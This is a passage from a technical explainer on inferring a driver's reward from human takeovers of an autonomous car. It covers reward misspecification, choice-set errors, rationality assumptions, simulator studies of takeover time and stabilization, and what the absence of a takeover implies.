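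The first kind is *potential shaping*. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state and add Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ (leaving out discounting). On a path from the lane edge to the center, the intermediate terms cancel and leave Φ(center) − Φ(edge). This total is the same for every such path, so choices between paths can't reveal the shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this remains true however rich the data. The shaping is mostly harmless because it leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged, whatever states the car starts from, as *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows. It can matter when the reward depends only on the current state and action. Shaping such a reward requires averaging Φ(s′) over the possible next states, and that average depends on how the car handles. A reward shaped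 this way for dry asphalt may therefore rank policies differently on a wet road.

The second kind of change affects the rewards of states and actions that never occur, and it is more serious for recoveries. Three seconds of steering from the lane edge to the center provide no information about junctions or overtaking. Learners usually extend the reward to such situations by assuming that it is a weighted sum of a few features, such as distance from the center and steering effort. A weight learned at the lane edge then applies everywhere, but only because of that assumption.

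More varied situations narrow the set of rewards that could explain the recoveries. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that a learner can recover the reward up to a constant if it sees the same reward pursued in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount rates. According to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a learner that can choose the environments freely needs only a few. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers different experts who share one reward, which could apply to a fleet with many supervisors. Takeovers on dry asphalt and on ice count as different environments if the supervisors want the same thing on both and know how the car behaves on ice. Even a hundred takeovers at different points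 in the same lane count as only one environment, because only the starting state changes.

### A missing risk makes the learner too strict

Suppose the supervisor takes over at the lane edge and has two ways back to the center. The supervisor gives a weight of 1 each to the summed offset from the center and to steering effort, and a penalty of 50 to leaving the road.

| Return | Summed offset | Steering effort | Chance of leaving the road | Total cost to the supervisor |
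|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Slow | 1.5 | 1 | 10% | 7.5 |

The supervisor steers back fast. Suppose the learner's reward has no term for leaving the road. If the weight on effort is fixed at 1 and the weight on offset is w, the total penalty is 0.5w + 4 for the fast return and 1.5w + 1 for the slow one. The fast return has the lower penalty only if w is above 3, so the learner infers that the supervisor minds being off center more than three times as much as they really do.

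A wrongly inferred reward also affects ordinary driving. When the car drifts one fifth as far, with no risk of leaving the road, a fast return has an offset of 0.1 and an effort of 0.8, and a slow one has an offset of 0.3 and an effort of 0.2. The supervisor would return slowly, at a cost of 0.5 instead of 0.9. A learner with w above 3 still prefers the fast return, so it jerks the wheel at every small drift. The model car trained with HG-DAgger also drove jerkily, but it had copied jerky steering, while this learner would choose it because of the wrong reward.

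More takeovers make the error worse. Suppose β is 1 and the true value of w is 1, and the learner compares that value with 5. In the learner's model, if w were 5, the fast return would score 2 points higher than the alternative, and the supervisor would choose it 88 percent of the time. If w were 1, it would score 2 points lower, and they would choose it 12 percent of the time. Each fast return therefore favors 5 over 1 by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and five in a row favor it by a factor of about 22,000.

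The learner eventually settles on the wrong value, w = 6. By the supervisor's own standards the fast return is 3 points better, so they choose it 95 percent of the time, and the learner reproduces that rate when w − 3 = 3. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that such learners generally behave this way when the reward is a weighted sum of features. As the number of recorded runs n grows, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but the error is measured from the best-fitting weights, which are the true ones only if the model is right.

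Testing the learner on more takeovers like these would not reveal the problem, because with w = 6 it predicts them perfectly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes more generally that, under a standard noisy model, any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability has some reward that explains it. A good fit is therefore poor evidence that the learner has found the person's own reward.

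Adding the missing feature removes the bias but leaves the weights undetermined. If v is the penalty for leaving the road, the takeovers now imply only that w + 0.1v = 6. Both the true weights (w = 1, v = 50) and the wrong ones (w = 6, v = 0) satisfy this equation. The harmless drifts provide a second equation. In those, the fast return scores 0.4 points lower for the supervisor, so 0.2w − 0.6 = −0.4, which gives w = 1 and therefore v = 50. The drifts would not have been enough alone either, because they contain no information about v.

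If the learner already knows that v is 50, it will find the right w from takeovers alone, though slowly. Each fast recovery still favors w = 5 over the true value, w = 1, but only by a factor of 1.05. About one recovery in 21 is slow, and each of those favors 1 over 5 by a factor of about 52, which more than offsets the fast ones.

### A wrong starting point makes the learner too lax

The opposite error can arise in *feature matching*, a common form of inverse reinforcement learning. The learner looks for weights under which its own driving would have the same average features as the recording. In the version that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour analyze, it minimizes

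L(θ) = J*(θ) − θ · φ̂

Here θ is the list of weights, φ̂ is the list of average feature totals in the recording, and J*(θ) is the highest total reward any policy can achieve under those weights, including a bonus for varied actions. The gradient of J* in θ equals the average feature totals of the policy that achieves it, so at the minimum these totals match the recording. But J* also depends on where the episodes start. If the learner calculates J* for drives that start in the lane center and takes φ̂ from recoveries that start at the edge, it looks for weights that give drives from the center the same average feature totals as recoveries from the edge.

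Suppose recoveries start 1.0 m off center, end at the center, and average 0.5 m off, while ordinary driving averages 0.1 m off. If a learner treats each recovery as a whole drive that began in the center, the obvious explanation for the 0.5 m average is that the driver didn't mind being off center.

As a simple model, suppose the learner assumes that the driver picks one offset x from center, between 0 and 1 m, for the whole drive, with probability proportional to exp(−w·x). An average offset of 0.1 m, as in ordinary driving, implies a weight w of about 10. An average of 0.5 m implies a weight of exactly 0, meaning that the driver is indifferent to where the car is in this range. If the supervisor was slow to react and the recoveries averaged 0.6 m, the weight would be about −1.2, and the learner would conclude that the driver wants to be off center.

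Recoveries should be compared with other ways of driving from the edge. Suppose the fastest possible return averages 0.4 m and never returning averages 1.0 m. If the supervisor chooses among averages in this range by the same formula, the recoveries' average of 0.5 m implies a weight of about 9.8, nearly the same as the weight inferred from ordinary driving. This close agreement depends on the invented figure of 0.4 m. The sign depends on it less, because the weight is positive as long as the recoveries average less than the middle of the range, here 0.7 m.

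The supervisor did the same thing in both cases, but the learner inferred too high a weight on offset when it left out the risk and too low a weight when it assumed the wrong start. A learner that makes both errors could infer a weight that is too high, too low, or close to correct by chance. So there is no general rule that training on takeovers makes a learner too cautious or too careless.

### Five false assumptions

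*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that nobody will realistically eliminate false assumptions from this kind of inference, except perhaps in very narrow domains. It is therefore useful to know what each of them does. For recoveries, five seem most important:

| False assumption | Usual error at the lane edge | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor chose the starting state | Being off center seems acceptable or even desirable | Start the learner's own calculation from the state at takeover |
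| The supervisor had options that they lacked | Unavoidable costs look like preferences | Limit the choice set to what this person could do from that state |
| The reward contains every feature that matters | Features that go along with the missing one get too much weight | Add the feature, and include situations where the two come apart |
| The supervisor chooses more precisely than they do | Clumsy steering looks deliberate, and the learner is overconfident | Estimate β for takeovers separately, and err on the low side |
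| Nothing after the hand-back matters | The point of release looks like the goal, or preparation for it looks pointless | Add the value of the state in which the supervisor lets go |

### What else the supervisor could have done

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) illustrates the problem of wrong options with a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy package of peanuts because they haven't noticed the cheaper one beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

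To measure the effects, Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating routes past lava in four grid worlds. The robot's model of the person's options could include too few options, too many, or a set that only partly overlapped with the true one. The best option overall could be one the person really had or one that appeared only in the robot's model. *Regret* is the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the true options.

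| Robot's idea of the options | Best option open to the person? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too small | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too large | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too large | No | 0.228 |
| Partly overlapping | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so most of the errors didn't change the robot's route. The high average in the last row comes from a few large failures, the worst with a regret of 24.7. These can happen when the person's choice is the worst of all the options the robot considers, which leads the robot to learn the opposite of what the person wants. In one case, the simulated person had only bad routes available and chose the one with slightly less lava, and the robot inferred that they liked lava and long routes.

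This mistake is easy to make with takeovers. Suppose a learner compares a recovery only with ordinary drives that never left the center. The recovery has the largest offset and the hardest steering, so the learner infers that the supervisor likes large offsets and hard steering. But those ordinary drives were no longer available to the supervisor, and the comparison omits the relevant alternative of letting the car run off the road.

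Freedman and colleagues also prove that a wrong choice set does no harm on average if the person would make the same choice from the wrong set as from the right one, and if mistakes in one direction are as likely as mistakes in the other. Takeovers are unlikely to satisfy the second condition, because a learner that doesn't account for the drift before the takeover errs in the same direction every time.

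Researchers disagree about what to assume when it is unclear which options the person had. Freedman and colleagues suggest making the choice set too large if in doubt. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend making it too small. Their example is a person who steers a robot arm with a joystick and can't avoid spilling at least 75 percent of a cup of coffee. A robot that thinks the person could have kept the cup upright will conclude that they wanted to spill. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, if the person is perfectly rational, overestimating the options can make the robot certain of the wrong reward, while underestimating them at worst teaches it nothing.

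The regret figures suggest a way to reconcile the two. Extra options did harm only when they were better than what the person did. For a takeover, an engineer usually knows which options are better. Every path that avoids the drift is better than the recovery but was impossible by the time the supervisor acted, so the engineer should leave it out. Bad paths from the point of takeover, such as steering too late or not at all, can safely stay in. A perfectly smooth return is harder to classify, because the car could have followed it but the supervisor may not have been able to steer it.

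Jonnavittula and Losey's method comes close to this. It compares each demonstration with versions that are noisier, use fewer inputs or hold the inputs steadier. For a takeover, the version with the fewest inputs might be letting the car drift on. Ten students tested the method on three tasks with a real robot arm whose controls kept them from showing what they wanted. The method recovered their goals more accurately than one based on the assumption that they could demonstrate anything. It would not fix a missing feature, however. If the reward had no term for leaving the road, the learner would still have to fit the fast return with a large penalty for being off center.

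### How precisely people choose

A supervisor who has just grabbed the wheel may steer less precisely than one who has been driving for an hour. A learner that uses the same β for both will then treat the recovery as stronger evidence about the reward than it is. In the lane-edge example, a supervisor with a β of 1 chooses the slow return about 4.7 percent of the time. A learner that assumes a β of 2 calculates that the true weights would produce this choice only 0.25 percent of the time, so it counts a single slow recovery far too heavily against those weights.

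Ghosal and colleagues found in simulations that overestimating β does much more damage than underestimating it. They prove that if a person makes a poor choice, the probability of that choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person chooses perfectly, the true reward remains among the best explanations at any β. They recommend estimating β for each type of feedback by asking people to pursue a known goal and measuring how well they do. In a study with seven people, this helped with demonstrations, which slippery controls made difficult, and did no harm with simple comparisons between two routes. For takeovers, this suggests estimating β separately for the decision to intervene and for the steering that follows. But staging realistic emergencies to measure β would be much harder than asking people to navigate a grid.

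Skalse and Abate seem to contradict this, but their proof assumes unlimited data, no restrictions on the reward, and one β for all states. Under those assumptions, a wrong β does not affect how the inferred reward ranks policies, because doubling β has the same effect on behavior as doubling every reward. In the experiments of Ghosal and colleagues, the learner had five pieces of feedback and a fixed list of 1,000 candidate rewards, so it had too little data for errors to average out and could not rescale the reward freely. A supervisor who steers precisely in the lane center but poorly at its edge would need a different β in each place.

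According to Skalse and Abate, a learner using the noisy-rational model is sure to rank all policies correctly only if its description of the person contains no other error. If only the best policies matter, the description can be wrong in many ways, provided that the best action in each state is also the person's most frequent one. An erratic supervisor who steers too hard as often as too gently may meet this condition, but one who habitually oversteers will not. If the learner is wrong about how the car responds to steering or how much the supervisor discounts the future, it may get even the best policies wrong.

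Clumsy steering can also be corrected without inferring a reward. Sagheb and Losey's *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* lets each recorded action shift within a set radius so that the whole data set fits a simpler policy. Robots trained this way on data from 20 people generally did better than robots trained with standard behavior cloning. The method assumes that the intended action in each state is close to the recorded one. It might soften an overly hard turn at the lane edge, but it would not change the state in which the turn is made.

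### What happens after the hand-back

A recovery prepares the car for what happens after the supervisor lets go, so a learner that counts reward only up to the release can infer the wrong reward. If the supervisor spends an extra second straightening the car before letting go, that effort brings no benefit within the recording. The learner has to explain it by a low penalty on effort or a preference for straight wheels. If the supervisor lets go 0.3 m off center because the car can correct the rest itself, the learner may infer that 0.3 m off center is as good as any other position.

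The repair is to score each option by its reward up to the release plus the value of the state in which it ends:

total(c) = r(c) + V(s_end)

If every option ends in the same state, V is the same for all of them and cancels out. Otherwise the learner needs an estimate of V, which depends on how well the supervisor expects the *car* to drive from the end state. A supervisor who distrusts the car will bring it closer to the center before letting go. As the car improves, the same supervisor may release it earlier, and the learner should not mistake this for a change in what the supervisor wants.

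The supervisor may also have a fixed idea of how a recovery must end. Freedman and colleagues simulated a person who considered only routes that ended at the goal, although a route that never reached it would have avoided the lava entirely. The robot wrongly assumed that the person had considered and rejected this route, and that one error caused a regret of 0.666. Similarly, a supervisor may think a takeover is finished only when the car is back in its lane. If so, they would never consider stopping on the shoulder, and it would be wrong to conclude that they had rejected it.

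### When known irrationality helps

Systematic mistakes can make a person's reward easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four possible rewards that differed in how much the driver valued speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the learner learned almost nothing about which was true. A driver who planned only three steps ahead overtook by going off the road if they valued speed highly enough, and merged normally otherwise. Watching this driver removed about half of the learner's uncertainty.

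The benefit depends on knowing that the driver is shortsighted. When the learner instead assumed noisy rationality with a fixed β, it often did worse than if it had ignored the driver and kept its initial beliefs. In many cases, the learner did much better when it assumed the right type of bias, even if it had the strength wrong. Ghosal and colleagues found that adjusting β also recovers some of the loss for shortsighted people, but not for people who are too optimistic about what will happen.

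A supervisor who takes over in an emergency probably plans only a few seconds ahead. If the learner takes this into account, the supervisor's reactions may reveal priorities that calm driving would hide, such as whether they would rather brake hard or swerve. Otherwise, the learner may infer a preference for hard braking when the supervisor only lacked time. To model this correctly, an engineer needs to know how drivers behave in the first seconds after a takeover.

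## How drivers behave just after taking over

Researchers have studied the first seconds after a takeover mostly in driving simulators. In a typical experiment, a volunteer plays a game on a phone while the simulated car drives itself. The car then issues a *takeover request*, a signal to take control before the automation reaches a situation it can't handle, and the computer records the driver's steering and pedal use. Researchers usually want to find out how much warning drivers need, but the recordings also show how driving changes during those seconds.

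### Takeover time, quality and stabilization

*Takeover time* is the interval from the request to the start of manual driving. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found that researchers disagree about when manual driving starts. Some say it starts when the driver's hands return to the wheel, others at the first deliberate input. An input usually counts as deliberate if the driver turns the wheel more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10 percent of the way. But *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) lists steering thresholds from 0.25 to 10 degrees, so the same driver could have a noticeably different takeover time in another laboratory.

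*Takeover quality* is how well the driver handles the car after taking over. Its measures include the distance to obstacles, speed, position in the lane, and how smoothly the driver steers and brakes. These measures can conflict. Liang and colleagues point out that a long minimum time to collision counts as safe, but that drivers often achieve it by braking abruptly, which is uncomfortable. A takeover with an excellent safety score may therefore be a poor example of how the driver likes to drive.

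*Stabilization time* runs from the driver's first input until their driving settles into a steady pattern.

In the lane-edge example, there is no takeover request, so takeover time starts when the drift becomes noticeable. This time largely determines where the recovery begins. A car drifting sideways at 0.3 meters per second moves about 0.5 meters if the supervisor needs 1.6 seconds to take over, and about 0.8 meters if they need 2.7 seconds. Two supervisors who want the car to drive the same way can therefore begin recovering from quite different states.

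### Requested takeovers and free choices

*A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* describes Lu's three types of takeover. A driver may choose to take over, for example to change lanes, or may have to, for example because the car is leaving its lane. In the third type, the car requests the takeover, which is compulsory.

How drivers behave after taking over also depends on what they were doing beforehand. With partial automation, which the standards body SAE International calls Level 2, the driver has to watch the road all the time. At Level 3, the driver may read or play a game until the car requests a takeover. A safety driver in a prototype is closer to a Level 2 driver, but is paid to watch and probably has far more practice at taking over.

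Most of the experiments concern requested takeovers at Level 3 or above, whereas most of the takeover data discussed so far come from people who watched the learner and decided for themselves when to step in.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of results. It combines 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants and reports 520 average takeover times, one for each experimental condition. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds, a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds and a range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Because the standard deviation is calculated from averages, it understates how much individual drivers differ. The averages also leave out drivers who never reacted.

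Many of the studies compared two conditions directly, which allows some conclusions about causes:

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time available instead of short | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
| Visual task without a handheld device, instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Other traffic instead of an empty road | +0.49 s |

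The last figure rests on five or fewer studies.

Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time to do so. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing a driver's ability to take over quickly from their motivation to do so. Without an immediate danger, people check the mirrors and adjust their seat before they take the wheel. A slow takeover in a calm situation is therefore weak evidence that the driver was unprepared, and a learning system that estimated competence from takeover time would often be wrong.

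A supervisor's experience also matters for learners, because if the second takeover comes a second sooner than the first, later recoveries will tend to start from milder states, even though the supervisor wants the same thing throughout. Participants in 92 of the 129 studies went through more than one condition, so the overall mean takeover time is probably too short for a driver's first takeover.

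In a newer meta-analysis of 51 studies, Sekadakis and Yannis found that shorter takeover times went with harder acceleration and braking, sharper sideways movement, more variation in lane position and moderately more crashes. Drivers react quickly when they are already in danger, so this doesn't mean that reacting quickly causes crashes. In another newer review, Liang and colleagues similarly conclude that tight time limits lead to overreactions. They also found that the warning times researchers recommend range from 5 to 15 seconds, and argue that no fixed value suits all drivers and situations.

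### How long the driving takes to settle

A driver who has just taken over may not yet be driving normally. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) combined two simulator experiments, one with 30 drivers and one with 28, with 704 takeovers in total. The drivers played a puzzle game on a smartphone while the car drove through a city. Five seconds before the automation became unavailable, the car sounded a tone and showed a countdown on the windshield display. The drivers took over at crosswalks, before a lane change at a complicated intersection, in a school area, and to park.

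Gruden and colleagues divided the time after each takeover into windows that started every two seconds, from 0 to 12 seconds. They compared every pair of windows, once using two-second windows and once using overlapping five-second windows. They considered a measure stable from the first window that did not differ significantly from any later one.

| Measure | Stable from (2-second windows) | Stable from (5-second windows) |
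|---|---|---|
| Share of time looking away from the road | 2 s | 2 s |
| Pupil size | 6 s | 6 s, with a further drop at 12 s |
| Steering variability | 8 s | 8 s |
| Speed | 10 s | 8 s, after a brief plateau at 2 s |
| Heart rate | unclear | 10 s |
| Skin conductance | not by 12 s | not by 12 s |

Skin conductance, which rises as people sweat under stress, was still falling in the last window. Gruden and colleagues suspect that drivers stay agitated for some time after they can drive reasonably well again. If so, the agitation is no reason to distrust the later driving, though Gruden and colleagues warn that drivers might handle a second emergency worse during this period.

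The eight-second figure is less precise than it looks. It depends on which differences were statistically significant, so more data could have moved the point of stability later. The degrees of freedom suggest that Gruden and colleagues treated every takeover as a separate case, although each driver contributed 8 or 16 of them, which would overstate the statistical significance of the differences. Most of the change also came early. According to the appendix of *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, steering variability had made 44 percent of its total change by the window starting at two seconds, and 92 percent by the window starting at eight.

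Gruden and colleagues describe the steering as settling down, but their appendix seems to show the opposite. It labels each difference as the later window minus the earlier one, which would mean that steering variability rose by about 0.21 radians over the recording. The share of time spent looking away from the road would also have risen, which would be odd for people who had just put down a game, so the signs in the steering and gaze columns may be reversed. If the signs are correct, the drivers may have steered more because the lane change or parking maneuver was getting under way, rather than because they had difficulty resuming control.

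Other researchers report longer times. Gruden and colleagues cite three experiments by Kim and colleagues in which drivers said "stable" once they felt in full control, on average after 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds. They also cite a 2023 study by Zhang, Fard and colleagues (not the group behind the meta-analysis), in which about a quarter of drivers still spent more than 10 seconds of each minute outside their lane for over five minutes after the takeover.

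### What the recorded actions mix together

The hazard, the need to get used to the controls again, and an incomplete picture of the traffic all affect how a driver acts just after taking over. Each could distort an inferred reward differently. This is an inference from the driving studies, which measured people but did not train learners on the results.

A driver with little time to respond to a hazard brakes hard. Cao, Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment by Roche and Brandenburg (2018) in which drivers pressed the brake pedal significantly further when they had less time. If the learner's reward has no term for the obstacle, the learner has to explain the braking by something else, just as leaving out the risk of running off the road inflated the penalty for being off center. It could infer that the driver doesn't mind harsh braking or strongly dislikes speed. Either way, it may brake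 hard in traffic where the driver would have coasted.

A driver who hasn't steered for several minutes has to relearn how strongly the car responds to the wheel. They may turn it slightly too far and then correct. A learner that treats these corrections as deliberate will infer that the driver cares little about keeping steering effort low.

A simple model shows how large the error can be. Suppose the learner assumes that a driver picks a steering input u with probability proportional to exp(−w·u²), where w is the penalty on effort. The variance of u is then 1/(2w). If the standard deviation of steering is three times its normal value just after a takeover, the learner will infer a penalty one ninth of its true value. A car trained on that reward would be penalized only lightly for weaving.

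A driver who has just looked up from a phone doesn't yet know what the surrounding cars are doing, so it would be sensible to slow down and leave extra room until they find out. In Gruden and colleagues' experiments, mean speed fell by about 1.9 meters per second between the first window and the one that started at four seconds, then partly recovered. Some of the slowdown was surely due to the crosswalks and the school rather than to uncertainty about traffic.

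The learner may mistake this caution for a lasting preference for large gaps. Suppose a driver chooses the gap g to the car ahead that minimizes

a·g + p·k/g

where a is the inconvenience of hanging back, p is how likely the driver thinks it is that the car ahead will brake suddenly, and k is how much they mind the resulting danger. The best gap is √(pk/a). If the driver puts p four times as high as usual because they haven't yet checked the traffic, they will leave twice the usual gap. A learner that assumes the usual p will infer a k four times too high, and will keep the doubled gap even when it can see perfectly well what the traffic is doing.

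These causes are hard to separate in a single recording, because a driver who brakes may be avoiding an obstacle, testing the pedal and gaining time to look around, all at once. Comparing groups of drivers can help. Drivers who were already steering by hand when the same obstacle appeared would show the response to the hazard without the other two causes. Drivers who take over on an empty road would mainly show the adjustment to the controls.

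Some evidence suggests that the influences can vary independently. Gruden and colleagues describe work by Choi and colleagues in which a mentally demanding task before the takeover made drivers finish changing lanes later. A visually demanding task instead made their steering more variable after the lane change.

An attentive safety driver should be more aware of the traffic than someone playing a game, and will probably have less trouble with the controls. But if they step in only when the car is doing something dangerous, a larger share of what they do will be a response to the hazard. Recordings from attentive supervisors therefore may not be closer to ordinary driving overall.

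### From the simulator to the road

Only 5 of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined used a real car. They warn that people in a simulator may feel little danger and so react more slowly, although effects such as the delay from holding a phone may well go in the same direction in a real car. De Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021) question the standard simulator experiment in *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?*

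Takeovers on real roads seem to be faster. A 2025 preprint of the review by Liang and colleagues cites 1,143 cases that Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi (2019) collected from four vehicle manufacturers. The manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and Liang and colleagues calculate an overall mean of 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the meta-analysis. Being on a real road may explain only part of this gap. The manufacturers' drivers were probably watching closely, while most participants in the experiments had another task. Holding other conditions fixed, Zhang and colleagues estimated that Level 2 drivers took 1.62 seconds and Level 3 drivers took 2.15.

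Real cars may also give much less warning than simulated ones. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) tested two real cars at the limits of what their automation could handle. In the scenarios where the cars left their lane, one requested a takeover an average of 0.56 seconds beforehand and the other 0.47 seconds. No condition in the meta-analysis had an average takeover time that short, so most drivers who waited for the request would begin their recovery after the car had left the lane. Training data from such takeovers would include states that rarely occur in the usual simulator experiment, which gives drivers several seconds of warning.

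Drivers behave differently again when there is no emergency. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, studied requests of this kind, such as a driver might receive before a planned exit. Claims Journal (2017) reports that 26 people drove a simulator at 70 miles per hour and received a request every 30 to 45 seconds. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to respond, and longer when they had another task. Requests this frequent can hardly have surprised them, so much of the spread probably reflects how rushed they felt. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) advises designers to consider the whole range, not just the average.

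In a study on real roads, drivers also resumed control faster as they gained experience. For *Drivers' Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System*, 20 people drove in rush-hour traffic around San Francisco in a car whose automation the researchers simulated.

### Takeovers that drivers start themselves

Zhang and colleagues left out takeovers that drivers chose freely, which have been studied less. *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation*, a simulator study of drivers who took control in order to overtake, notes that there had been little research on the quality of non-urgent takeovers that drivers start themselves.

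These takeovers may be very common in people's own cars. *Characterizing the use of Tesla’s Auto Lane Change Feature in Driver-Initiated Maneuvers* (2022) analyzed 5,154 lane changes by 19 drivers over more than 691 hours. The drivers changed lanes by hand more often than they let the car do it, even though they used Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, more than they drove manually. *Modeling Driver-Automation Interaction using A Naturalistic Multimodal Driving Dataset* (2022), which followed two drivers over 98 trips, reports that even small movements of the wheel or changes of speed can switch Autopilot off.

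A log of Autopilot takeovers may contain many in which the driver simply wanted to change lanes. A learner that treats every takeover as a rescue will wrongly mark the seconds of good driving before these lane changes as faulty. The human driving that follows them is more useful than driving after an emergency takeover, because the driver faces no hazard and has chosen a convenient moment. It may be the best evidence of intended behavior in takeover data, though only for maneuvers that people prefer to do themselves.

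Where drivers look could help show why they took over. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* models drivers' glances around 290 takeovers that they started without an emergency. A driver about to change lanes presumably checks the mirrors first, while one reacting to a sudden drift may not have time. But glances alone don't show how the driver then steered.

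### Would discarding the first seconds help?

If driving takes about eight to ten seconds to settle, an engineer might delete those seconds from the start of every takeover. Whether this is a good idea depends on what the data are for.

Discarding the first eight seconds after a takeover would usually be a mistake for a learner that copies actions. The recovery from the lane edge lasts about three seconds, so the cut would delete all of it, including the only human actions recorded in the states where the learner most needs help. Even if the steering is rough, it shows which way to turn, and without it the learner would again be prone to compounding error.

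Cutting the first seconds after a takeover makes more sense for a learner that infers how people want to drive in general, because it removes much of the response to the hazard. But some effects of the takeover remain. If the driver braked during the first eight seconds, the car starts the ninth second slower and farther from the car ahead, and a learner that ignores this may still infer that the driver prefers large gaps. Some drivers also need much longer than ten seconds to return to normal driving. And the cut keeps only long takeovers, which probably come from harder situations or from drivers who trust the car less.

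An engineer could instead adapt the cut to each driver, dropping everything after the takeover until the steering is as smooth as in that driver's ordinary driving. This requires a recording of their ordinary driving. It also introduces its own bias, because keeping only smooth stretches would make the driver seem to care about smoothness more than they do.

The learner should probably keep the early seconds but limit what it concludes from them. Expert Intervention Learning can do this by labeling the first few human steps "bad" as well as "takeover". A learner that infers a reward could instead use a lower rationality level β at first and raise it over the next ten seconds or so. That would make it less confident in what it infers from clumsy steering, but it wouldn't correct the doubled gap, which is a consistent choice based on incomplete information. To correct that, the learner needs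 to estimate what the driver had seen by the time they acted.

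## When people take over, and what it means when they do not

What drivers have seen also affects whether they take over. A driver supervising a car takes over only if they notice a problem, expect it to end badly, and think acting is worth the effort. Suppose the driver notices 80 percent of the car's drifts, expects half of those to end badly, and thinks three quarters of that half are worth acting on. The driver will then take over in 30 percent of all drifts. The other 70 percent are recorded as uninterrupted driving, and a learner can easily mistake them for good driving.

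Selection also affects the recoveries that are recorded. Suppose two supervisors share a car, and one takes over at the first sign of drift while the other waits until it reaches the lane edge. Most of the recordings will come from the first supervisor. If that supervisor also steers harder, the steering in the recordings will be harder than is typical of supervisors in general.

### What silence can mean

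Suppose the car is 0.4 meters to the right of center and the supervisor does nothing. They may approve of the position. They may prefer the center but tolerate 0.4 meters, which is what the good-enough region describes. They may be looking out of the side window, or they may have seen the drift and trust the car to correct it, perhaps wrongly. Approval would justify copying the car's steering, while tolerance would show only that the steering was not bad enough to make them take over. Inattention and misplaced trust are no evidence that the position is acceptable.

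A learner can be more confident that a stretch without a takeover was driven well if the supervisor watches closely and the car rarely errs. Suppose 10 percent of stretches are bad, and an attentive supervisor takes over in 90 percent of the bad ones and none of the good ones. A stretch without a takeover then has a 1.1 percent chance of being bad. If the supervisor looks away half the time, the chance rises to 5.8 percent. If the car also drives badly in half of the stretches, it rises to about 35 percent.

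In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that people missed a smaller share of a robot's failures when the robot was more competent. They had expected people to relax around the better robot and miss more. Sixty people supervised a robot arm that placed shapes in matching holes, and they could grab the arm and guide it at any time. The arm gave up its own plan while someone was moving it, so these were takeovers, although Wang and colleagues call them corrections. Left alone, the competent version of the robot would have succeeded in 75 percent of trials and the incompetent version in 25 percent. People let 2.8 percent of the competent robot's failures pass, compared with 11.3 percent of the incompetent robot's. They also stepped in needlessly in 9.8 percent of the trials in which the competent robot would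 have succeeded, compared with 2.0 percent for the incompetent one.

Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. Participants missed more failures in the first half of the session than in the second, which counts against another possible explanation, that they were tired from rescuing the incompetent robot three times as often. The sessions were short and participants believed their bonus depended on the robot's success, so the result may not hold for someone who has spent months in a car that rarely errs.

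Supervisors sometimes choose not to take over even when the robot is failing. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) describes a written procedure for operators of a robot that learns by trial and error. The operator completes the task in full for the first three to five episodes. After that, if the robot goes badly wrong, the operator lets it explore until time runs out, and demonstrates the whole task again only after five failures in a row. A learner that treated the lack of a takeover as approval would therefore count the robot's worst behavior as approved.

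Even when the supervisor is flawless, many behaviors can avoid a takeover. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) gives the example of a lander whose supervisor takes over when it is about to crash. The lander can avoid takeovers by landing well or by never approaching the ground. To choose among these behaviors, the paper's proposed method also uses the robot's initial policy.

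### MILE's model of the decision

In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) explicitly model the decision to take over, so that the learner can use steps with and without a takeover. A post by USC RASC, the robotics center at their university, illustrates the idea with a robot moving quickly toward a full glass of water. Most people would step in, because they expect the robot to knock the glass over. They would be less likely to step in if the glass were empty, because knocking it over would matter less. The decision therefore depends on what the person expects the robot to do and how bad the result would be.

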